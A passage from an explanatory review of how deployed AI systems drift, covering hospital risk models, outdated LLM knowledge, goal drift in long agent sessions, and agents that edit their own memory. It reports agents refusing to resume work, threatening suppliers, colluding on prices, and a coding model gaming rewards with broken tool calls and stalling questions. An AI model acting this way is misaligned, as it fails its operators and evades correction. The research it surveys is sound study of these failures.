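| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert stayed at 9% or 10% for two months, then more than doubled within four weeks. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

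It is less clear what had gone wrong. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, calls the alerts spurious and argues that the pandemic fundamentally altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be a change in P(Y given X). Wong and colleagues instead attribute the higher share of patients with alerts to a change in P(X), because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan signed both papers.

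Cancelling operations and sending healthier patients home raises the share of patients with an alert but not the number of alerts, so the extra alerts must have come from sicker patients, false alarms, or both. The counts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations because Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct.

A new disease can change what a symptom indicates without changing the old disease. Suppose 20 of every 100 feverish patients have bacterial sepsis. If 60 people with fever from COVID-19 join them, the share with sepsis drops from 20% to 12.5% (20 of 160). If a hospital retrained its model on data from those weeks, the model would give fever less weight, which would be a mistake once the epidemic had passed. Barboza and colleagues warn more generally that models may adapt to shifting correlations when the mechanism that produces the correct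 answer has stayed the same.

### Slow loss of calibration

A risk model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the event happens, so that about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event. Discrimination is the model's ability to rank patients by risk. The c-statistic, also called AUROC, measures discrimination as the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the event than to one who doesn't. A c-statistic of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If a well-calibrated model's predicted risks were all doubled, it would rank patients the same way but be badly calibrated.

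This is roughly what happened to EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) summarises a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted deaths | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Actual deaths | 4.1% | 2.8% |
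| Predicted deaths for each actual death | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so a hospital that tracked only the ranking would have noticed nothing.

Both P(X) and P(Y given X) seem to have changed. Patients became older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, so the model predicted more deaths. Actual deaths fell instead, which suggests that patients with the same risk factors had become more likely to survive. The researchers thought that better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare might also have made surgeons more willing to operate, in which case medical progress contributed to both changes.

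Sharon Davis and colleagues found a similar decline at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They built models of acute kidney injury from admissions in 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The share of patients with the condition fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the models increasingly overestimated the risk, though their c-statistics stayed near 0.75. According to *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis on the same hospitals, random forests and neural networks lost less calibration than regressions. The decline may have been uneven. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, recommend updating models in response to periods of rapid drift, not only at fixed intervals of one or two years.

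*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports such a decline in a sepsis model built on intensive-care records from 2008–2010 and used on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period.

These cases are evidence against the prediction, drawn from punctuated equilibrium, that a system's behaviour stays stable between changes to its parts. EuroSCORE's predictions became twice as inflated without anyone editing the model. The prediction can hold only if the incoming cases count as one of the system's parts, and then it no longer gives a hospital reason to be less vigilant between software updates.

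### Hospital systems followed for up to two years

The EuroSCORE study looked back over a decade. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody retrained them or changed their alert thresholds during that time. The table gives each measure before deployment, in the first six months of use, and after that.

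| System | Calibration slope | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A, deterioration of inpatients | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 |
| B, sepsis | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 |
| C, diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 |
| D, 30-day risk from scans | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predicted risks are too extreme. All four slopes fell, including those of systems A and B, where the AUROC barely changed.

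Kopanitsa describes the decline as gradual, not abrupt, but the published averages suggest there may also have been a small initial drop. Across the four systems, the mean slope was 0.08 below its validation level over the first three months, 0.11 below over the first six and 0.14 below over the first nine. An immediate drop of 0.05 followed by a decline of 0.02 a month would produce exactly those figures. Other shapes would also fit within the margins of error, but an initial drop is plausible because going live changes a model's environment. For example, a live model may have to make its prediction before a laboratory result arrives.

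Missing and late data were the best indicators of trouble. In system A, the standardised association with the calibration slope was −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.35 for late data, but only −0.05 for patients' demographics. Kopanitsa presents these results as associations, and two quantities that both drift for 18 months can be correlated without one causing the other. Missing inputs still have the practical advantage that a hospital can count them immediately, whereas it may wait up to two weeks to learn whether a patient had sepsis, and up to eight weeks for a confirmed diagnosis in system C.

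### Language models and facts that expire

Prior and colleagues wrote 115 questions about German laws that changed after 1 November 2024 and asked two models whose training data ended before then. Without outside sources, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right legal outcome in 40% of cases and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 24%. Many of the questions had only two possible outcomes, so some of these answers were correct by chance. Neither model gave fully correct reasoning for any question. With web search, they reached the right outcome in 47% and 63% of cases, respectively. When the researchers supplied only the versions of the law in force on the relevant date, the figures rose to between 83% and 87%.

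Model accuracy on medical guidelines varies more smoothly. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 questions about recommendations that had changed between editions of a guideline. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and an outdated one 15% of the time. Accuracy was lower for newer guidelines, falling roughly in a straight line from year to year, with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text. *LLMLagBench* (2025) adds that a model can have several partial cutoffs, because different phases of training add knowledge from different periods. A model may therefore already be out of date on topics that changed before its official cutoff.

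Both studies tested models once, with dated questions, and did not follow them through months of use. Their results still indicate that accuracy would fall gradually or abruptly depending on how many questions each change affects. Suppose a legal assistant gets equally many questions about each of 100 rules, and one rule changes every month. Overall accuracy then falls by one percentage point a month, for the same reason that the average of the ten refund agents rose gradually. If half of all questions concern a single rule and that rule changes, accuracy falls by 50 percentage points in a day.

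A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its knowledge is out of date. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 3,511 questions about facts such as who leads a government or coaches a team. The usual uncertainty checks had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.56 for detecting facts that had changed since training, where 0.5 is chance. A detector that used the models' internal activations scored 0.80 to 0.93. A company that rents its model through an API normally has no access to those activations, so it would do better to give the model sources with dates and keep them current.

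### Systems that change their own data

A deployed system can also change the world it makes predictions about. Suppose a model correctly estimates that a group of patients has a 30% risk of a heart attack, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. Only 15% have a heart attack, so the model appears to overestimate the risk. Van Calster and colleagues explain that nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment. If the hospital retrains the model on these results, the new version will predict 15%, and doctors who trust it may stop giving the treatment that lowered the risk.

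T-MACS is a model that assesses suspected heart attacks in emergency departments. The protocol for updating it, *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, notes that using the model changes both the mix of patients and the link between their test results and their outcomes. Kopanitsa also discusses this problem but did not measure how much of the decline it caused.

Feedback can also reinforce an error. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes a model that gives a patient a low risk score merely because the patient has had few tests. The score reassures the doctor, who orders no more tests, so the model still lacks the data that would raise the score. The paper calls this a "diagnostic deadlock" and presents it as a theoretical risk.

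The shop's fraud detector has a similar problem. If the shop refuses every claim it flags, it may never learn which of those customers were honest, and its records will make the detector look better than it is. Fraudsters can also learn from the refusals. Suppose one of them finds wording that always gets a refund, and the number who use it doubles every week. The shop would lose 1 refund in the first week, 2 in the second and 64 in the seventh, so more than half of the seven-week loss would come in the last week.

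How fast feedback develops therefore depends on how many people act on the system's output and how quickly they learn from one another. If a few doctors in a hospital try a model, the hospital's data will change slowly. If every ward must start following the model on the same day, the data may change within days.

### What makes the environment's effect slow or sudden

The best predictor of an abrupt decline is a single cause that affects most cases at once. COVID-19 had this effect in hospitals, and a change in the law affects everyone who asks about that law. Finlayson and colleagues list more ordinary examples, such as a new coding system for diagnoses or an update to the software that stores patients' records. These changes are usually scheduled, so the operator can test the system beforehand, whereas an epidemic comes with little or no notice.

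Gradual decline is more likely when many separate causes each affect a few cases. Surgeons improve their methods at different hospitals in different years, populations age, and medical societies revise their guidelines one at a time, so no single date stands out. A model may still appear to rank cases well for years while its predicted risks drift away from the real ones. Errors that recur at regular intervals suggest a cause tied to the calendar, such as the seasons. Vela and colleagues found that a neural network trained on three months of weather data had much stronger seasonal errors than one trained on a full year, so a system built on a short history is especially suspect when the season changes.

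These expectations are reasonable, but they rest mostly on evidence from hospitals and simulations, and a model can violate them. Vela and colleagues' neural network, for example, failed suddenly on data that had changed slowly. The shop can still gauge its risk of a sudden decline by counting how many of its requests depend on a single policy. If the requests are spread over hundreds of products and rules, it should expect a slow decline and compare this month's answers with those from a year ago.

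## What builds up inside one long session

An agent can change even if its model, instructions and requests stay the same, because the text it works from keeps growing. The harness adds each action and its result to the session record, and the model generates its next action from that record. After a few dozen steps, the agent's own work may fill most of the context.

Suppose the shop's refund agent works through a queue of claims in one session and wrongly refuses a customer who has no receipt. Nothing in the record marks this refusal as a mistake. When another customer without a receipt writes, the earlier refusal is still in the context. Language models tend to continue a text consistently, so the agent is more likely to refuse again. Some agents also carry notes from one session to the next, but the mistake can repeat within a session without them.

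Researchers disagree about how the loop affects an agent over a long session. Errors might grow a little with every turn, or rise and then level off, or the agent might work normally until a single event ends the run.

### Drift that grows with the history

Goal drift is an agent's departure over time from its assigned goal. To measure it, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimizing carbon emissions. Some of the available shares suited this goal and the rest suited a competing one, such as profit, so an agent could not serve both with the same money. The main drift score compares each run with an undisturbed one. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into shares that suit its assigned goal in the undisturbed run and 60% in the test run, its score is 0.2.

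In one test, emails and news articles pressed the agent towards the competing goal without ordering it to change. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for funds that were supposed to seek profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for funds that were supposed to limit emissions. Adding a few sentences that told the agent to pursue only its own goal and ignore the other greatly reduced the drift.

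A harder test gives better evidence of accumulation. The agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary step, then notice when it had reached a target and return to limiting emissions. Arike and colleagues made the temporary phase last up to 64 trading quarters, and all four models drifted more after longer phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, but it kept a few that it should have sold after the longest phases, which ran to more than 90,000 tokens. The other models also failed more often by keeping shares they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones.

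Context length alone doesn't seem to cause the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead kept the incoming messages and replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of meaningless replies in the context. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. But most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

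The study shows that more history brings more drift, but it can't show whether a single run changes gradually, because the score is cumulative and the published curves average 20 runs. Suppose an agent with the same budget every quarter buys only the right shares for 15 quarters and only the wrong ones after that. Its cumulative score would be 0 in quarter 15, 0.25 in quarter 20 and 0.5 in quarter 30. The chart would show gradual drift even though the agent switched completely in one quarter.

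### Drift inherited from another model

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and a score based on the current portfolio, so an agent that corrected itself could return to zero. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and both the standard and "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The thinking versions reason at length before answering. Under pressure from emails and news, every model except GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal for 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations.

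Most of these models did much worse when they continued a run that another model had begun. Menon and colleagues took one 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and let each newer model manage the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3 and the standard Gemini generally drifted further after taking over. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. The test used only this one starting run, so the models might rank differently on another.

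This matters to any business that switches models mid-task. If the shop uses a cheap model for routine messages and passes difficult conversations to a stronger one, the stronger model also receives the cheap model's mistakes. The same would happen if an alias switched to a new snapshot during a long session, so tests that start from an empty context may make the new snapshot look safer than it is.

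Menon and colleagues also tested whether models would follow their own past behaviour. Each model sought profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt to demand low emissions and ran ten more quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the thinking version of Claude usually did too. Qwen3 and the standard Claude consistently kept seeking profit. In nearly every run, the model followed one goal or the other completely.

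The task encouraged the apparently abrupt change in that result. The two goals required different shares and the prompt told the agent to use its whole budget, so any compromise broke the instructions whichever goal the agent followed. An agent with many partly compatible aims, such as satisfying customers and limiting refunds, has far more room to compromise.

Mixtures did appear in another test that used the temporary-goal design. GPT-4o-mini ran the fund for 32 quarters under the temporary goal and for ten more after it should have switched, and then a newer model took over. Most newer models spent new money on the right shares but kept the shares they inherited, so the portfolio would change slowly even if purchases changed at once. For example, if GPT-4o-mini had bought only the wrong shares, with equal budgets and stable prices, those shares would still make up 81% of the fund (42 of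 52 quarterly budgets) after its successor had bought only the right ones for ten quarters. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently got back to zero.

Some of this apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included shares the fund already held. How well a model obeyed its system prompt was a poor predictor of how well it resisted drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3 followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it drifted in several other tests. The Gemini models mostly obeyed the user, although they had switched goals without trouble when the system prompt itself changed.

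Most models recovered better in a simulated emergency department. The agent's instructions were to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pressed it to put the sickest first. When models continued from GPT-4o-mini's record of resisting or yielding to this pressure, only Qwen3 still drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues think it probably helped that the task was simpler, since the agent only had to sort a queue. They also note that models may prefer one of the two rules. Drifting towards treating the sickest patients first is hardly a sign of decay, so a drift score needs a goal that the model has no independent reason to reject.

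### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift rises to a limit instead of growing indefinitely. They gave a test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, the same conversation and compared the probabilities each assigned to possible next tokens. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. They describe its path from turn to turn with a recurrence, a formula that calculates each value from the one before:

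D_(t+1) = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

Here D_t is the divergence at turn t, g is its systematic tendency to rise or fall from that level, η is random noise, and δ is the effect of any correction, such as a reminder of the goal. If g is negative when D is high and positive when D is low, it acts as a restoring force that pulls the divergence back towards a stable level, the equilibrium.

To look for this force, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the changes between turns:

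D_(t+1) − D_t = a + b × D_t + noise

A negative b means high values of D tend to fall and low values tend to rise. The estimated equilibrium is −a/b, the value of D at which the line predicts no change. For the smaller Llama model without reminders, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the equilibrium was 20.4.

| Model | b, no reminders | Equilibrium, no reminders | b, reminders | Equilibrium, reminders |
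|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

Reminders lowered the smaller Llama's estimated equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6, which Dongre and colleagues present as evidence that operators can control drift. But the larger Llama's estimate rose. The smaller model's new equilibrium isn't stable either. The series returns to equilibrium only if the slope is between −2 and 0, and this slope is −2.44, so every deviation changes sign and grows by 44% at the next turn. A value 1 point too high would be followed by values 1.4 too low, 2.1 too high and 3.0 too low.

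The negative slopes are also weak evidence of a restoring force. If the divergence at each turn were drawn independently around a fixed average, the expected slope would be −1, because an unusually high draw tends to precede a lower one. Three of the six slopes are within 0.05 of −1. Even a random walk, which has no restoring force, usually produces a negative slope over so few turns.

The runs were also very short, and a curve that is flat for ten turns could easily rise later. In one task, a model rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules on length, tone and layout, while the user asked for a chattier style and personal anecdotes. In the other, models played customers of shops and airlines for about ten turns. Reminders did help there, lowering the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raising a judge model's ratings by about half a point or more on a five-point scale.

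*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested the effect over longer histories and also found a plateau. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged computer code, online comments and meals. Each model judged an item either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The earlier turns raised the chance of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and 5 turns had the same effect as 50. Judgments shifted about twice as much on items the model was already unsure about as on clear ones.

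The change was small and came early, within the first five turns. Even a balanced history made "no" more likely. About 7% of the answers could not be classified as yes or no, and in the worst case these could account for most of the average effect. In a follow-up, though, one small Llama model's probability of answering "yes" kept changing between turn 5 and turn 50.

If the shop used a model to approve refunds in batches, a plateau this early would mean that shorter batches do little to reduce the bias. A batch of ten would reach almost the full bias by its sixth claim, just as a batch of fifty would. Temkit recommends a fresh context for every item or, where that costs too much, batches that mix likely approvals with likely refusals.

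### Sudden breakdown in a simulated business

The most dramatic failures come from a much longer test, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and send a helper agent to restock the machine. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens, though the model's context held only the latest 30,000. Agents could save notes in files and databases. Each model had five runs.

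Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in assets, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Many failures began with the same small misunderstanding. On the morning of the expected delivery date given in a supplier's email, the agent acted as though the goods had arrived, but they would come later that day. The helper then reported that it had nothing to stock. A person could have waited a few hours, but the agents looked for someone to solve the supposed problem.

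In its shortest run, Claude declared the business closed after a failed restocking. When the daily fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a financial crime and then refused to resume work. An o3-mini agent began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which did nothing, and kept doing so for about 1,300 messages. Each failed call added another example of the wrong format to its context. Arike and colleagues' idea that agents copy their own patterns seems to fit this run well, although nobody tested it there.

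These breakdowns began suddenly and then developed gradually. One Claude 3.5 Haiku agent sent emails threatening legal action against a supplier for allegedly taking its money without delivering. Over weeks of daily messages, its deadline shrank from 30 days to one second. Agents rarely recovered. One that did, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent, stopped useful work near message 245. More than 800 messages later, it reread the delivery email, noticed its date and began selling again.

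Backlund and Petersson asked whether agents failed because their context had filled up. The table shows the average day each model stopped selling and the average day its 30,000-token window filled up.

| Model | Sales stopped | Window full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Day 102 | Day 51 |
| o3-mini | Day 86 | Day 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | Day 71 | Day 57 |
| GPT-4o | Day 65 | Day 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Day 50 | Day 47 |
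| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Day 35 | Day 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Day 25 | Day 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Day 15 | Day 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Day 8 | Day 32 |

They found a correlation of only 0.17 and concluded that growing input doesn't explain the failures by itself. But the figure depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Across the other eight, the correlation is 0.81. Even that doesn't show that a full window causes failure, because an agent that does little each day fills its window on a later day and may also make its first serious mistake later.

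The dates are better evidence, because they show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context window filled. Further growth can't have caused its failure, since the window stops growing once it is full. Forgetting is still a possible cause, because the software starts discarding old messages at that point, and seven of the nine models stopped selling afterwards. But in a separate test of GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger window did worse than those with a smaller one, which counts against forgetting as the main problem.

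### Newer models in longer simulations

Developers have long since replaced the models in the 2025 results, and the benchmark has changed too. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a second version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and other disruptions. In a conference talk, Petersson (2026) put the benchmark's length at 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests on the same slide.

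In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude had the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. The agents behaved badly but could still run a business, and their misconduct might not show up in a chart of their profits.

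*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested still newer models on a larger business, with 20 machines, a shared warehouse, 1,372 products and 40,000 yuan in starting capital. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash each ran the business three times, for 180 simulated days each time. All 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital, which suggests that current models are less prone to the complete collapse seen in the early benchmark. Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat a simple rule-based program.

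In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly during days 136 to 165 than during days 16 to 45. Shi and colleagues compared only these two periods, so they can't say whether growth slowed steadily or in steps. They also caution that the weather, holidays and stock levels differed between the periods. All the runs took place in the same simulated world, which may partly explain the slowdown.

An agent's past actions can continue to affect it through changes that build up in its business, as well as through the text in its context. One Kimi agent bought the same bundle of 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, although some of them had not sold at all in that time. It ordered 80 more units of one of these when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. Starting a new session would have removed the agent's old messages, but not the surplus stock.

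An agent can repeat a mistake it has already corrected, as one GLM agent did. On day 163, the software rejected four of the agent's restocking orders because the warehouse had too few units, and the agent corrected them. Five days later, it placed the same four impossible orders and made the same correction. Someone who counted only uncorrected errors would have missed this repetition.

### Constant, rising and falling hazard

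These results are easier to compare in terms of a hazard rate, the chance that a run fails in the next moment, given that it hasn't failed yet. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a constant hazard in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). The chance of success then halves with every fixed addition to the length of the task, as a radioactive substance loses half its atoms in every half-life. If T is the half-life, the chance of lasting until time t is:

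S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

An agent with a half-life of two hours succeeds on 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Each failure is abrupt, but the risk of failure stays constant during a run, so an agent that has worked for three hours without failing is as likely to get through the next hour as one that has just started.

A half-life of two hours can also occur with a hazard that changes over time. The table compares a constant hazard with one that rises in proportion to time, S(t) = 2^(−t²/4), and one that falls, S(t) = 2^(−√(t/2)). The last column assumes that the shop can split a four-hour job into four one-hour sessions, each with a fresh context, without losing anything between them.

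| Hazard | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | Four fresh 1-hour sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 71% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Rising | 84% | 50% | 6% | 50% |
| Falling | 61% | 50% | 38% | 14% |

Restarting makes no difference if the hazard is constant. It helps a lot if the hazard rises, and it hurts if the hazard falls, because each new session brings back the risky first hour. So the shop should find out which pattern its own runs follow before it decides to clear its agent's context every hour.

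An agent's chance of making an error at each step would rise during a session if mistakes in its context caused further mistakes, as Sinha and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Suppose the chance is 1% per step, plus one percentage point for every error already in the context. The agent would make about 0.6 errors on average in 50 steps, 1.7 in 100 and 6.3 in 200. If earlier errors had no effect, the averages would be 0.5, 1 and 2.

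This feedback can start only after the first error. In the example, the chance of a first error stays at 1% per step however long the agent works, so a task that fails at the first error would have a constant hazard. The hazard would rise on a task that tolerates a few errors, and the same agent could then appear to wear out.

The experiments fit these patterns only loosely. Arike and colleagues' results suggest that the hazard rises as the agent's record of the old behaviour gets longer. In Temkit's judges, the chance of a biased verdict rose within five turns and then mostly stayed the same. For the early vending agents, the hazard was probably highest around deliveries, because the fatal misunderstanding usually arose then. An agent that had learned to wait for the goods might have been safer than a new one, but five runs per model are too few to estimate how the hazard changed.

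Mixing different tasks can also hide the pattern. Suppose half of the shop's tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of four hours. Overall, 67% of runs would survive the first hour, and 78% of those still going after three hours would survive the fourth. The hazard appears to fall because most runs on the harder tasks have already failed, even though the hazard is constant for each kind of task. To avoid this mistake, the shop should record when each run first goes wrong and compare runs on similar tasks.

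### A drift curve from a simulation

Rath's widely cited paper *Agent Drift* (2026) seems to offer this kind of time course. It covers 847 workflows in which several agents worked together on business tasks. Detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions and then accelerated. A stability index, scored from 0 to 1, fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first hundred and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Rath suggests that drift starts to reinforce itself once enough has accumulated.

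All of these workflows were simulated. Rath modelled the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and describes the resulting performance figures as projections. The 73 interactions and the later acceleration are therefore results that depend on the simulation's assumptions, not observations of deployed agents. The paper blurs this distinction in its limitations section, which refers to data from financial services and to observation windows of up to 18 months.

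The evidence of harm is also partly circular. Rath classifies systems with a low stability index as drifting, then finds that drifting systems need about three times as many human interventions and have about six times as many conflicts between agents. But the index already includes the rates of human intervention and agreement between agents, so a system with many interventions and conflicts would score as unstable by definition.

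The paper's mechanisms are still plausible. Irrelevant text can crowd a context, and one needlessly long reply can encourage another. Rath's proposed remedies, such as summarizing old exchanges and showing the agent examples of its early work, are worth testing on real systems. But a company would have little reason to end every session at interaction 73, because that number results from Rath's assumptions. It could use its own logs to find where its agents begin to fail.

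## What an agent carries from one session to the next

A new session starts with an empty context, but many agents write files that later sessions read. Suppose a shop's refund agent writes in one of these files that customers without a receipt are usually lying. When the session ends, the agent loses the conversation that led to this conclusion but keeps the file, so it may go on refusing honest customers for months.

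Some researchers expect many small, reasonable updates to add up gradually to behaviour that nobody approved. Others expect an agent to behave as trained for a while and then switch suddenly to a different pattern. Neither side has strong evidence yet, and some of their results fit the other side's view better.

### What an agent can change about itself

OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, became popular in early 2026. OpenClaw and similar systems begin each session by loading a set of text files into the system prompt, and the agent can edit these files while it works (*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, 2026). Further training, the last row below, happens outside OpenClaw.

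| What changes | Where it is kept | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and memories | A long-term memory file and daily logs | "Photos are enough proof of damage" |
| Self-description | A file that sets out the agent's character and values | "I am quick and generous" |
| Skills and tools | A folder of instructions and small programs | A program that works out partial refunds |
| Further training | The model's weights | A model retrained on last month's conversations |

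*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) points out that programs in the skills folder run directly on the computer, without a language model reading them first. A faulty refund program repeats its error every time it runs, while a misleading note might not affect the next answer.

An agent may also lose information it meant to keep. Just before shortening a full context, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save lasting notes. But *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that memory between sessions was "fairly unreliable" in its live experiments.

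Some companies already train a deployed model on its own work. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, described how it turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and releases a new version of its coding model every five hours. At that pace users get about 34 versions a week, so the tiny jumps between versions could look like a smooth trend. According to a summary on daily.dev, the model also learned unwanted behavior. It made broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and asked unnecessary questions to put off making edits.

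### Tallam's five layers

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides an agent into five layers that can change. The first is pretraining, which gives the model its basic knowledge and abilities. The second is post-training alignment, which shapes its usual conduct, including what it refuses to do. The three layers above these are the agent's self-description, its stored memories, and any later changes to the weights that the agent's own behaviour helps cause.

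People can read a self-description and compare it with last week's version. They can also read the memories, but can't easily tell how strongly each one will affect a decision. Changes to the weights show up only in behaviour. Tallam combines these differences in a score called governance load, which estimates how hard a layer is to supervise:

g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects behaviour, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, and o is how easily someone can observe it. All four run from 0 to 1, and ε is a constant, 0.05, that keeps the score finite when o is close to zero. The score for memory is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60 = 0.61.

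| Layer | Rate of change | Effect on behaviour | Reversibility | Observability | Governance load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Later changes to weights | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

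Tallam chose these values as illustrations and did not measure them. The ranking depends heavily on reversibility. If the shop kept dated copies of its agent's notes and weights, and could restore them as easily as it can restore the self-description, both scores would drop to 0.05. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, so a reversibility of 0.10 seems too low for a company that keeps its old weights. However, an agent restored from an old copy loses anything useful it has learned since.

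Tallam's main claim is that the typical danger is "compositional drift" rather than abrupt misalignment. Each update looks sensible on its own, but together they produce behaviour that nobody authorised. In the shop, the agent might note over several months that customers like quick answers, that a photo is enough proof for cheap items, that regular customers rarely cheat, and that staff are too busy for routine questions. A manager might approve each note and still be surprised that the agent now refunds almost everyone without checking.

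The layers also affect one another. A self-description that emphasises speed influences which events the agent saves, so its memories come to emphasise speed too. Those memories remain even if the manager later restores the old self-description. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem.

### Restoring the original self-description

To test the ratchet, Tallam gave GPT-4.1-mini a self-description with instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty, then replaced it with an edited version with instructions to be concise and decisive and to give few caveats. While the edited version was in use, the agent received five messages from users who wanted fast, confident answers, and decided whether to store them. Tallam then restored the original description and kept the memories.

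The agent answered five workplace questions, such as whether to approve a vendor's contract with one vague clause. A second model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers from 1 to 7. The "edited style" column below shows how closely the answers matched the concise, decisive description.

| Condition | Edited style | Preference for action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
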